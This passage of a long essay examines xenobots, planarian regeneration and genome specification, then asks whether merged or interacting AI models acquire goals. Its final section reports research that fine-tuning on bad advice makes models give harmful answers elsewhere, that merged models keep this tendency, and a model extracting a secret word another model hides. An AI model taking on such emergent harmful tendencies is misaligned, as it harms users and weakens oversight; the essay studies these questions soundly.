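The correction is valid if samples differ only because they contain different individuals. Samples can also differ because of how they were handled that day or which parents the eggs came from, and averaging over more individuals doesn't remove such differences. If these differences alone produced a variation of 0.35 in both groups, the correction would turn it into 2.5 for xenobots and 1.1 for embryos. The embryos' reported figure is also a reason for doubt, because it implies that for a typical gene, normal embryos of the same age vary by more than the average level of activity. Sequencing xenobots and embryos one at a time would settle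 the matter. Until then, the evidence that xenobots are exploring anything is weak.

About 19 of the xenobots' extra genes, or 3.5 per cent of the final list, also become active in human tissue after death, compared with 1.6 per cent of skin genes. Pai and colleagues raise the possibility that the cells experienced the making of the xenobot as the death of the embryo. But these genes are mostly involved in immunity, stress and insulin signalling, and the injury of cutting tissue out of an embryo could switch on stress genes without any such experience.

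### A dish on a loudspeaker

The final list also included genes involved in hearing and touch, such as the gene for stereocilin, an inner-ear protein. Pai and colleagues therefore tested whether xenobots respond to sound. They put a dish on a loudspeaker and played a 300-hertz tone, quiet enough that the liquid didn't visibly move. They filmed each xenobot for ten minutes each before, during and after the tone.

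Before the tone, the seven mature xenobots mostly rotated. While it played, they moved in straighter lines or arcs and their peak speed rose (P < 0.01). Afterwards they went back to rotating. Nine one-day-old xenobots, which had no cilia yet, stayed still throughout, so the tone's vibration wasn't carrying objects around the dish. Five embryos of the same age as the mature xenobots glided as before, which suggests that the tone doesn't speed up cilia in general.

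The controls don't rule out the explanation suggested by Kriegman's point. Vibration might tip a sphere slightly, or reduce its contact with the gel beneath it, and so change the direction its cilia push. The one-day-old spheres couldn't reveal this effect because they had no working cilia, so tipping them wouldn't alter their path. The embryos had working cilia, but a long body is probably harder to tip than a ball. They had also received tricaine, an anaesthetic that stops muscle movement by blocking sensory-motor responses. The drug was a sensible way to isolate the cilia, but it makes the embryos a poor test of whether normal animals can sense the tone.

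The experiment therefore only partly answers Kriegman. It shows that an outside stimulus can reversibly change how a whole xenobot moves, but it doesn't identify a mechanism linking sensing to movement, which Pai and colleagues leave to future work. They could silence the stereocilin gene and see whether xenobots still swim normally but stop responding to the tone. Showing that xenobots steer would require a further test, in which the vibration comes from one side and its source is then moved. A xenobot that was steering toward or away from the source should correct its course.

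### Electrical pulses and chemical memories

Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, wanted to let a user type an instruction in English and have a computer choose the electrical pulse to control a xenobot. They analysed 155 archived recordings of xenobots that had each received one pulse. Long pulses stopped the xenobots, while short ones left them moving, sometimes faster than before. The length of the pulse had no effect on which way they turned or on whether a resting xenobot started to move.

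So the pulse slows the xenobots, or occasionally speeds them up, but doesn't steer them. This fits Blackiston's comparison with wind-up toys. However, Le and colleagues varied only the pulse's duration, and a different stimulus might affect turning.

Claims that xenobots have memory refer to quite different things. The University of Vermont's *scientists create next generation living robots* describes a test of a light-sensitive protein added to xenobots in 2021. Ten xenobots swam for two hours around a surface with one lit spot, and three changed colour. The colour change recorded exposure to the light for the experimenters' use rather than the xenobots'.

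*Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct* (Cowing, 2026) summarises a preprint on xenobots without added proteins. Researchers briefly exposed the xenobots to an extract of frog embryo cells or to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Both treatments changed the xenobots' paths and the flow of liquid around them, without changing how the cilia beat. Each also caused distinct long-term changes in the cells' gene activity and physiology. The images of changed movement come from four xenobots exposed to the extract and five exposed to ATP.

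*ELM-CLAIM*, a framework for judging claims about engineered living materials, reserves "memory-like" for a change that outlasts the stimulus and alters later behaviour. By that standard, researchers would have to show not only a lasting change in gene activity but also that xenobots exposed to ATP later behave differently from unexposed ones, for example when exposed to it again. Damaged cells also leak ATP, and an extract of broken cells contains much of what an injury releases, so the xenobots may have been showing an ordinary wound response.

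Showing that xenobots learn would require further controls. Abramson and Levin recommended methods from behavioural psychology. The simplest case is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a harmless stimulus. The single-celled *Stentor*, for example, contracts when tapped but stops responding after enough taps. With xenobots, an experimenter could repeat the 300-hertz tone until the response faded, let them rest, and check that it returned. Recovery after rest would help distinguish habituation from damage or ageing, which matters because xenobots live for about two weeks. The recordings in the sound study each included the tone only once, so they can't show habituation.

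Levin is an author of both the sound and the pulse studies. Laboratories outside the project have grown ciliated frog skin and balls of airway cells, which sceptics already considered ordinary. The response to sound and the chemical memories need independent replication more.

### Looking for an end state that the cells regulate

The newer experiments add little to xenobots' results on the five tests. Pai and colleagues found that mature xenobots contain very similar numbers of cells, but this is weak evidence of a common end because the builders cut similar patches from similar embryos. If xenobots regulated their size, they would reach the usual number of cells even when built from half a patch or two joined patches. None of the experiments blocked the cells' usual way of making or moving a xenobot, so they don't test whether the cells can reach the same end by different means.

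If the position of its cilia makes a xenobot rotate, it would rotate again after any passing disturbance. Its return to rotating after the tone may therefore only resemble error correction. The chemical traces show that a brief event can have a lasting effect on the cells. That effect would count as a target that someone can change separately only if it included a new form or movement that the xenobot restored after damage.

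Varley, Pai and colleagues (2025) offer a method for measuring how cells in tissue without neurons coordinate their activity, in *Identification of brain-like complex information architectures in embryonic tissue of Xenopus laevis*. Coordination is a property of the group, and a group goal probably requires it. But cells can coordinate without correcting anything, so coordination alone doesn't show that the group has a goal.

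The number of ciliated cells would be a better test, because researchers can already suppress these cells. Suppose untreated xenobots of a certain size have about 400. An experimenter could make spheres of the same size in which a quarter of the skin comes from embryos treated to prevent ciliated cells from forming. If each ciliated cell only keeps its usual distance from its neighbours, the untreated skin will produce its normal 300. If the group regulates the total, the untreated skin should keep adding ciliated cells until there are about 400, even far from the treated patch, where each cell's immediate surroundings are normal. A group that regulates the total should also lose the surplus when a patch of ciliated skin is added to a finished xenobot.

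If the total returned to 400, experimenters could next give the treated quarter cilia that form but can't beat. The xenobot would then have the usual number of ciliated cells but less power to swim. If the rest of the skin still added more ciliated cells, the cells would be regulating something closer to movement than to number.

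## Does the genome specify the body plan?

A xenobot's cells have the same genome as the frog embryo they came from, yet they form a swimming ball instead of part of a tadpole. Whether this shows that the genome doesn't specify the tadpole depends on what "specify" means. A genome could contain a description of the body. It could determine the body, given a particular egg and surroundings. Or a difference between two genomes could cause a difference between two bodies.

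*Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) uses Conway's Game of Life to show how local rules can produce patterns that appear nowhere in the rules. The game also helps separate the three meanings. It runs on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off.

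If the game starts with three squares in a horizontal row, the two end squares turn off and the squares above and below the middle one turn on. The row is now vertical, and at the next step it becomes horizontal again. A block of four squares never changes, because each has three neighbours that are on.

The rules contain no description of a flipping row or a block, but together with the starting squares they determine everything that happens. Under the same rules, the row flips and the block stands still because their starting squares differ. Changing the rules can also change what happens. If a square needed exactly two neighbours to stay on, the row would still flip, but the block would vanish after one step.

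A large animal's genome is too small to hold a complete description of its body. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, so even one bit per cell would take 5,000 times as many bits. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, make this argument for organisms in general, but it doesn't work for all of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 959 body cells and a genome of about 100 million letters, which leaves some 200,000 bits per cell. Even a large animal's genome could hold a coarse description, such as "two eyes, five fingers". The better reason to doubt that genomes contain any description of the body is that biologists have read them and found only sequences for making molecules and for controlling when cells make them.

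### Four views of what the genome does

The sea urchin biologist Eric Davidson saw the genome as a control programme. In *The regulatory genome and the computer*, Istrail, Ben-Tabou De-Leon and Davidson (2007) describe several hundred thousand control modules in an animal's genome. Each module is a stretch of DNA that can bind transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. One module may switch on its gene only if two factors are both present, another if either is present, and a third unless a repressor is present. Many of these genes encode transcription factors that bind to other modules, so the modules form a network.

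*From Genes to Gonads* describes a well-studied part of this network. β-catenin that the mother left in the egg enters the cell nuclei at the bottom of the embryo and starts a cascade there. In the small cells at the very bottom, the protein Pmar1 represses another protein, HesC, which would otherwise keep the genes for building a skeleton switched off. The same DNA therefore leads to skeleton in one place and not in another, depending on where the β-catenin was.

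Peter, Faure and Davidson turned the network into a computer model in which each gene is on or off, described in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (2012). The model very accurately predicted hourly gene activity in four regions of the embryo for the first 30 hours. It also reproduced the effects of disabling genes and of rearranging the embryo. They concluded that the regulatory code alone could explain gene activity, but they had also given the model the embryo's changing geometry and the speed at which genes act. The model also doesn't predict how the tissue folds into a gut.

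Deichmann (2023) reports in *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* that Davidson considered a genomic programme logically necessary because development is nearly the same in every member of a species. But this consistency only requires that embryos reliably inherit whatever development depends on, and they inherit an egg cell as well as a genome.

The second view starts from that point. In 1990, the biologist Frederik Nijhout argued that genes supply materials that cells use as needed, rather than controlling development. Susan Oyama, a founder of developmental systems theory, similarly treated the genome as one of several resources, along with the egg and its surroundings, none of which directs development.

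A cloning experiment from 2005 supports this view. Yong-Hua Sun, Zuo-Yan Zhu and colleagues removed the nuclei from goldfish eggs and replaced them with nuclei from common carp. The seven resulting fish had only carp nuclear genes, but their number of vertebrae was in the range for goldfish, so the egg influenced part of the body plan.

Mitchell and Cheney would reply that the previous generation's genome directed the making of the egg. This is often true. For example, a pond snail's mother's genes, not its own, determine whether its shell coils to the left or right. If the cloned fish laid eggs, they would form under carp genes, so on this account the next generation should have the spines of carp. But Levin notes that membranes and the cell's internal skeleton pass from cell to cell alongside the DNA. In 1965, Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that when some rows of cilia on a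 single-celled *Paramecium* were reversed, its descendants inherited the change for hundreds of generations without any change in their genes.

The third view is Levin's own. He holds that the genome specifies proteins, the "hardware" of each cell, and that the behaviour of groups of cells is the "software" that produces anatomy. Levin argues that this makes it generally impossible to work backwards from a desired body to the genes that would produce it. For example, nobody can predict whether an animal made from equal numbers of frog and axolotl cells would have legs as a larva, although both species' genomes are known. This is a fair point about prediction, but it is weaker evidence about what genomes determine. In the Game of Life, the rules and the starting squares determine what a pattern will do, even though running it is often the only way to find out.

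Mitchell and Cheney offer the fourth view, that the genome is a compressed generative model. They compare it with an autoencoder, a computer program that learns to compress many pictures, such as pictures of horses, into a small set of numbers and to expand those numbers into new pictures of horses. A single number usually doesn't correspond to a leg or a tail. In their comparison, evolution compresses the information and the embryo expands it. The embryo also has to build the machinery for this expansion as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently.

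This view explains why most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits, while breeders can still change one trait without changing everything else. Similarly, in an autoencoder for faces, a combination of numbers can control age without affecting whether the face has glasses. But the other views are also consistent with these facts, and Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question what the compressed numbers would correspond to in a real genome.

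### How far the four views agree

All four views reject the idea of the genome as a blueprint. Istrail and colleagues write that what the control modules do depends entirely on the state of their cell. *The Evolution of Biomineralization through the Co-Option of Organic Scaffold Forming Networks* follows Davidson in placing the instructions for the body in gene networks, and adds that the egg sets the initial conditions. Mitchell and Cheney accept that one could call the genome and the egg together the generative model. They also credit Levin with similar observations, and Levin uses the autoencoder comparison too.

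Both views are consistent with the idea that a genome, an egg and suitable surroundings jointly determine the body, apart from some random variation. They differ more over where to look for explanations. Davidson expected explanations to come from mapping which genes switch which others on and off. Levin expects groups of cells to have set points that an experimenter can change without altering any gene.

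These expectations are compatible. In the model by Werner and colleagues, genes could set all four chemical rates that fix the morphogen source's share of the body, and the cells would still restore that share after a cut. Cells could therefore pursue a proportion that the genome determines, and showing that they correct it wouldn't reduce the genome's role.

### When a gene makes the difference

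Homeotic mutations replace one part of the body with another. Fruit flies with certain mutations in the gene *Antennapedia* grow legs on their heads in place of antennae. Changing one gene can determine which of two complicated structures develops, but this doesn't mean that the gene contains the instructions for building a leg.

In 1995, Walter Gehring's group switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae that become legs and wings, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene had the same effect, and the eyes it produced were fly eyes. The gene determined whether an eye formed, while the rest of the fly determined what kind of eye it was. *Gene regulatory networks* accordingly describes function as a property of the system in which a gene acts, not of the gene itself. Levin could call *eyeless* a trigger for a routine that builds eyes, and Davidson could call it a gene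 near the top of a hierarchy, but both would predict the same result for this experiment.

Some planarian species can't regrow a head from a piece cut from the rear half of the body. In 2013, three teams, led by Jochen Rink, Phil Newmark and Kiyokazu Agata, each restored head regeneration in a different one of these species. All three did so by reducing Wnt signalling, which acts through β-catenin.

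Vila-Farré, Rozanski and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms*, looked at how general this is. They cut 36 kinds of field-collected worm at five levels along the body. In 18, at least 80 per cent of pieces regrew a head at every level. Another 14 fell below that rate at one or more levels, and four, all marine, never regrew a head. The team tried to silence the β-catenin gene in five species with poor or limited regeneration. Four species produced heads or head-like structures, in proportions ranging from 11 of 11 pieces in *Cura pinguis* to 1 of 7 in *Bdelloura candida*. In the fifth, the silencing method barely worked.

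Silencing a gene doesn't change the DNA, so these worms already had the genes needed to regrow a head, which is unsurprising because they grow heads as embryos. If they also store a target that includes a head, that evidently isn't enough to make them regrow a lost head.

"Rescue" may overstate the result. In species that regenerate well, silencing β-catenin also produces heads at wounds that should grow tails. The treatment may force a head to form without restoring the worm's ability to grow the right structure at each wound. A milder reduction in β-catenin that produced heads at forward-facing wounds and tails at backward-facing ones would be a more convincing repair.

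The experiments also don't show that the species differ because of their β-catenin genes. When Vila-Farré and colleagues measured the protein in the tail tips of 13 kinds of worm, the amounts varied more than tenfold and tended to be higher in poor regenerators, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that selection for laying eggs may have raised Wnt activity and harmed regeneration as a side effect. Silencing β-catenin did nearly eliminate the yolk-making glands in one species, but the glands survived in two others.

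### Limbs that keep their own size

In 1931, Victor Twitty and Joseph Schwind exchanged limb buds between embryos of the large tiger salamander and the smaller spotted salamander. When the animals had plenty of food, the grafted limbs grew to the normal size for the donor species, so a spotted salamander could end up with one limb far larger than the opposite limb.

The host supplied the graft's blood and hormones, so the difference must have come from something in the limb itself. The donor's genome is the obvious candidate. The graft also carried other things from its donor, but by then its cells had divided many times since the egg, diluting whatever the egg contained.

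The oversized limb is also evidence about whether a salamander's body as a whole has a goal. If the host's tissues compared its limbs with a target for the whole animal, they should have slowed the graft's growth or sped up the growth of the host's own limb. They apparently did neither, and each part grew to its own size, as Metcalf's thymus grafts did. Any correction would have to happen within the limb, and the experiment doesn't show whether the limb measured its length or just grew at a certain rate for a certain time.

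*On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, September 2026) uses a computer model to suggest how evolution might change size without redesigning a whole body. The model grows emoji from a single cell on a grid of artificial cells. Every cell uses the same small neural network, which stands for gene regulation, to update its state from its own state and its neighbours'. Training adjusts the network's 12,416 numbers until the finished pattern resembles the chosen emoji.

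The team asked how little they had to change to make a fish wider or taller. The network's first layer contains a 96 by 96 table of connection strengths, or 9,216 numbers. Multiplying a column of 96 numbers by a row of 96 gives another table of that size, which they added to the first. They treated the second layer, a 32 by 96 table, in the same way. The whole change therefore depends on only

(96 + 96) + (32 + 96) = 320

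numbers, about 2.6 per cent of the total. One such change controlled the fish's width and another its height. The same two changes also rescaled a lizard and a fire extinguisher, without further training, while largely preserving their details.

This worked because the networks for all these emoji were variations on one shared network. Two salamander species likewise inherit most of their machinery from a common ancestor, so a small, coordinated change in gene regulation could plausibly enlarge many parts in proportion. Levin co-wrote the paper, but the result fits Davidson's view at least as well as his own, because the team changed the part of the model that stands for gene regulation, which Levin's comparison treats as hardware.

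The model also has no physical forces, and its numbers don't correspond to particular genes. Davidson objected to treating such a simulation as an explanation. Deichmann quotes him saying that Meinhardt had explained the stripes of fruit fly embryos perfectly, "except it doesn't happen to be how it works". Hartl and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They searched for a general change that would turn networks that can't regenerate into ones that can, but didn't find one, which makes the flatworms look more remarkable.

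### Different genomes in one worm

Planarians that reproduce by tearing themselves in two don't begin each generation from a single egg. If a neoblast acquires a mutation, its descendants carry the mutation into later generations alongside cells that lack it. After many years, the cells of one worm can have slightly different genomes, yet the worm still regenerates normally. Levin takes this reliability as evidence that anatomy doesn't depend closely on the genome.

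Averaging could explain much of it. Take the body 100 units long whose morphogen gradient has a λ of 33.3. If 5 per cent of the cells at the source have a broken copy of the morphogen gene and release none, the concentration at the source falls by 5 per cent. Each border then moves by

33.3 × ln(1/0.95) ≈ 1.7 units

which would be hard to notice, although nothing has corrected it. Neoblasts with more harmful mutations may also divide less often and gradually disappear.

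The patchwork protects a worm from scattered differences between its cells, but not from a change they all share, such as silencing β-catenin throughout the body. A better test would be to disable the morphogen gene in half of the source cells. Unless the other cells compensated, the borders would move by about 23 units, so borders that stayed in place would be much stronger evidence that the group regulates its anatomy.

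### Is "software" more than context?

If anatomy is like software, as Levin's comparison with computers suggests, a brief signal should be able to switch a body to a different lasting form without changing its genes. The two-headed planarians fit this prediction.

The comparison with a computer fits less well inside the cell. A program is separate from the computer's circuits, but Istrail and colleagues point out that DNA is both a physical part of the control system and the code. Transcription factors are also both, since they do the switching and their combination is the input for the next step. They add that the network rewires itself as the embryo grows, whereas "conventional computers do not develop as they work". They conclude that hardware and software are not usable concepts for the genome.

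Levin partly agrees. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) list the distinction between software and hardware among those that recent technology has undermined. They say that anything counts as a computer to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it. By that standard, the value of the term "software" depends on whether it lets biologists do anything they couldn't do by thinking of cells as responding to their surroundings.

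Biologists generally accept that one genome can lead to several outcomes. The temperature of a turtle's nest can determine the sex of the hatchlings, and an ant can become a worker or a queen. Mitchell and Cheney's account allows for such cases because a generative model can contain several stable forms. They also expect the model to contain stable forms that evolution never selected.

Xenobots, the swimming balls of frog skin, seem to be another example of ordinary context dependence. Their cells have lost their usual neighbours and signals, and their changed gene activity doesn't require a stored program. One could test for a more lasting change by opening a mature xenobot and grafting its skin onto a young tadpole. If the cells settled into ordinary flat skin, the ball would have been a response to isolation. If they still tended to close into a ball among normal neighbours, they would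 have retained something from their time outside the embryo.

The change in the two-headed worms goes beyond ordinary context dependence because it outlasts the treatment that caused it. An ant's development into a queen is lasting in the same way, and a switch with two positions is enough to explain either. Software can take a huge number of forms and be copied from one machine to another. To show something equivalent in planarians, researchers would have to record the voltage pattern of a round-headed species, briefly impose it on a pointed-headed one, and get a round head that grew back after later cuts. If the head instead kept the shape typical of the worm's own species, as the grafted salamander limbs kept their size, the genome would be the better place to look for what determines head shape.

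## What do these cases suggest about goals in recombined AI systems?

Frog skin evolved to cover a frog, but a patch cut from an embryo can become a swimming ball that evolution never selected. Developers train AI models for one use and later combine them in new ways, by averaging two models into one or by having many copies interact. If new arrangements of cells do things that nobody selected for, new arrangements of AI components presumably can too. Some researchers also suggest that the combination could acquire goals that none of its components had.

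Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call this possibility a key challenge for AI safety. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that a fully automated corporation might have motivational states distinct from those of the AI agents in it.

Xenobots support this argument as far as new behaviour, but not its last step, from new behaviour to new goals. Nobody has shown that a xenobot corrects itself toward some end state of the whole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals.

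The last step is possible, though. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI by trial and error. One component, the actor, chooses actions that the other, the critic, scores highly. The critic adjusts its scores to predict the actual reward. Neither component maximises the reward on its own, but the pair does. If the designer changes what earns a reward, the critic's scores change and the actor's behaviour follows. The pair therefore has a goal that neither component has, and the designer can change that goal separately. But a designer combined the two for this purpose, so the example doesn't show that such a goal can arise by accident.

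### Numbers that sort themselves

The simplest computational test of the idea uses no AI. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) adapts three textbook methods for sorting numbers. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but here each number moves according to its own rule. Under the bubble rule, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the insertion rule, it moves left one place at a time, once the numbers to its left are in order. Under the selection rule, it can jump several places at once. Its target is at first the leftmost position, and it swaps with the number there if that number is larger. Otherwise the target shifts one place to the right.

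Zhang and colleagues then randomly assigned one of two rules to each number in rows of 100. The rows still sorted themselves completely. During the sorting, numbers with the same rule clustered, although neither rule takes into account which rule any number follows.

A row of six shows how this can happen. Bold numbers follow the selection rule and the rest follow the bubble rule:

4 **5** 6 **1** 2 **3**

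No two neighbours have the same rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bold numbers move first. The 1 swaps with the 4 at the far left, the 3 takes second place from the 5, and the 5 takes third place from the 6:

**1** **3** **5** 4 2 6

Now four of the five neighbouring pairs match. The bubble numbers then move one step at a time, and the clusters break up again:

**1** 2 **3** 4 **5** 6

The clusters formed because one type moves faster than the other. Zhang and colleagues favour the same explanation, and their measurements fit it. Selection rows needed about 1,100 swaps, while bubble and insertion rows needed about 2,450 to 2,480. In the table, 0.5 means half of all neighbours match, as they do at the start. In the control runs, both "types" followed the same rule and differed only in their labels.

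| Rules mixed | Highest share of matching neighbours | Highest share in control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Selection and bubble | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The controls also rose above 0.5, probably because the peak of any fluctuating number lies above its average. The effect is modest compared with the controls, and smallest for the two rules with similar speeds.

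In another version, each value from 1 to 10 appeared ten times, so equal numbers could stay in any order. The clusters in the two mixes with selection then lasted to the end. Zhang and colleagues describe the clustering as aiming for a specific value, such as 0.69. I doubt this follows, because a row that starts in order with 90 per cent matching neighbours would stay at 90 per cent, since no rule would trigger a swap. The clustering is a new behaviour of the group, but it isn't a goal, because nothing corrects it and it therefore fails the test of dependence on error.

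The sorting itself does better on the five tests. The rows reach the same order from any shuffle, and they can partly work around frozen numbers, which can't move on their own. With one frozen number that others could still move, bubble rows always sorted perfectly. With three, an average of 2.64 numbers ended up out of order, still fewer than when a central program did the sorting. Bubble and insertion rows also temporarily lost order, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, more often when they contained more frozen numbers.

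Zhang and colleagues write that the rules are "purely open-loop with no feedback". That seems slightly too strong, because each number's rule compares it with another number before moving it. But the comparison involves only those two numbers, much as a cockroach's leg responds to a gap between neighbouring cells, and nothing measures the order of the whole row. Every number's rule also included the goal of sorted order from the start.

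When Zhang and colleagues gave one type of number the opposite goal, so that it sorted downward, the rows settled at 38, 43 or 74 per cent sorted, depending on the mix. None of these figures appears in the rules the numbers follow. The rows simply settle where the opposing pushes balance, as in the imagined worm whose cells pulled its head toward two different widths.

### Averaging two models

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works by multiplying and adding billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and developers can adapt a trained model to a new task with a little more training, called fine-tuning. Merging combines two such models without further training. In the simplest method, each new weight is

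θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding weights in the two parent models and λ is the first parent's share.

Merged models can sometimes do things that their source models cannot. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged Japanese and mathematical models into one that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. But a search program tried many mixtures and kept those that scored well, so the designers selected for the new ability, as the xenobots' builders selected for distance travelled.

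*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a case closer to an unselected ability. A finance model misread a figure in a company's table, and a mathematics model wrote about something irrelevant. The model made by merging them found both figures and did the calculation correctly. Each original model seems to have supplied half of the skill. The merged model had a new ability but showed no sign of a new goal.

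Some traits appear abruptly as the proportions of a merged model change. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, merged two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which marks the end of its written reasoning with a special tag. Merged models usually produced the tag if that parent's share was at least 50.4 per cent, and generally didn't if it was lower. The trait came from that parent, though someone who saw only the merged models might think it had no earlier source.

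The most informative study is Zhou and Rodolà (2026), *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, which examines traits that fine-tuning produces without anyone training for them. For example, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical model with a financial one, the merged model kept 83 to 96 per cent of this broader tendency. When they merged the medical model equally with a harmless one, at most 1 per cent remained.

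They also tested whether merging could create such a trait, using models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two such tasks together succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time at extracting a secret word that another model was hiding. Models trained on only one of the tasks succeeded at most 9.5 per cent of the time, and the best merge of those single-task models reached 12.6 per cent.

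Merging falls short partly because it can only combine the weight changes made by training on each task separately. Suppose a model has three weights, and training on one task changes only the first while training on the other changes only the second. No mixture of these changes can alter the third weight. If training on both tasks together changes the weights by 1, 1 and 2, the squared size of the change is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and merging can reproduce only 2 of that 6, or a third. Zhou and Rodolà found that merging could reproduce 30 to 37 per cent of the actual change from joint training.

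Merging could still create a new trait, because a small change in weights can change behaviour sharply, as the DeepSeek tag did. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may behave unsafely even when their parents don't. But that could simply be because merging has damaged a model's safety training. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) reports that merged models typically perform somewhere between their parents.

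Merging models is also a poor analogue of building a xenobot, because a xenobot's frog cells remain separate and have to coordinate, while a merged model no longer contains its parent models as separate parts.

### Conventions in a population of models

Groups of interacting models are closer to groups of cells. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents running on the same language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its instructions described a game with one partner and didn't mention a group.

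Every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack.

Their own data suggest that remembering earlier rounds biases even single agents towards one letter. In a simpler game with only the letters Q and M, they gave single agents of one model every likely memory and recorded the next choice. Agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time with no memory, and 56.3 per cent of the time after two rounds, averaged over eight possible memories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M in 84.8 per cent of cases. Without a bias between the letters, an agent with the mirror-image memory, Q against M and then M against Q, would have chosen Q equally often, but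 it did so in only 45.1 per cent of cases.

This one pair of memories accounts for nearly four fifths of the bias toward M. So the bias was present in each agent, not just in the group, but an agent with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. The group is needed to produce the memories and to amplify the bias.

With one model, a group that began in agreement on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without an outside push. Flint Ashery and colleagues explain this with attractors, as in the marble's bowl, although it looks like a group returning to its preferred state. In other groups, agents that always played the other letter could overturn an agreement. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

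Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what their training data says about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that the models' answers assumed a single opponent. If each pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed on one.

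The reply convincingly explains how agreement arises, but it doesn't show that agreement is a goal of the group, because each agent was only trying to match its current partner.

### Do agents coordinate beyond what each one explains?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game that requires agents to complement each other. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all then guess 6, it is 60. They can reach 55 only if some agents guess differently from others.

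Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, and another gave each agent a personality. The third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". To find coordination, Riedl calculated

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, t is the round, and I measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. S is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the sum of what the separate guesses predict. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, would reserve the word "emergent" for groups that carry information of this joint kind. Two coin tosses are a simple example. Neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but together they do.

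After correction for bias, S was typically above zero in all three conditions. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5 per cent of them passed the test individually at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce.

A second measure, more relevant to goals, is how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. It was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. So the groups with plain instructions, which had the clearest evidence of joint information, showed no stable coordination toward the target. Even in the third condition, three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair. Success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions.

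These groups do respond to error, and Riedl could change the hidden number without changing the agents. But the group got its goal from Riedl, whose instructions told every agent to match the total, and the game made the comparison for them.

### Measuring goal-directedness in a single model

Researchers have also developed ways to measure how far one model pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate pursuit from ability with the score

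(actual result − random result) / (best possible result − random result)

where the best possible result is what the model would achieve if it fully used the abilities it shows on smaller tasks. Suppose that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 16.5 cm, and full use of its ability to measure blocks would give 17.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times. In some tasks, a fifth of the model's actions changed at random, so it had to recover from mistakes it hadn't made.

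Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, but the presence of a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went toward it. As with Wright's plankton, separating two things that usually go together showed that the model was following more than the goal it had been given.

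Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map, including the goal's location, from the model's internal activity. Nobody has found anything as explicit in an embryo. A better test would be to change the goal's location on this map and see whether the model moves to the new location.

Both methods start from a goal the experimenter supplied. To find a goal that nobody supplied, researchers would have to propose one and then try to disrupt the system's progress toward it.

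### Where the analogy with cells breaks down

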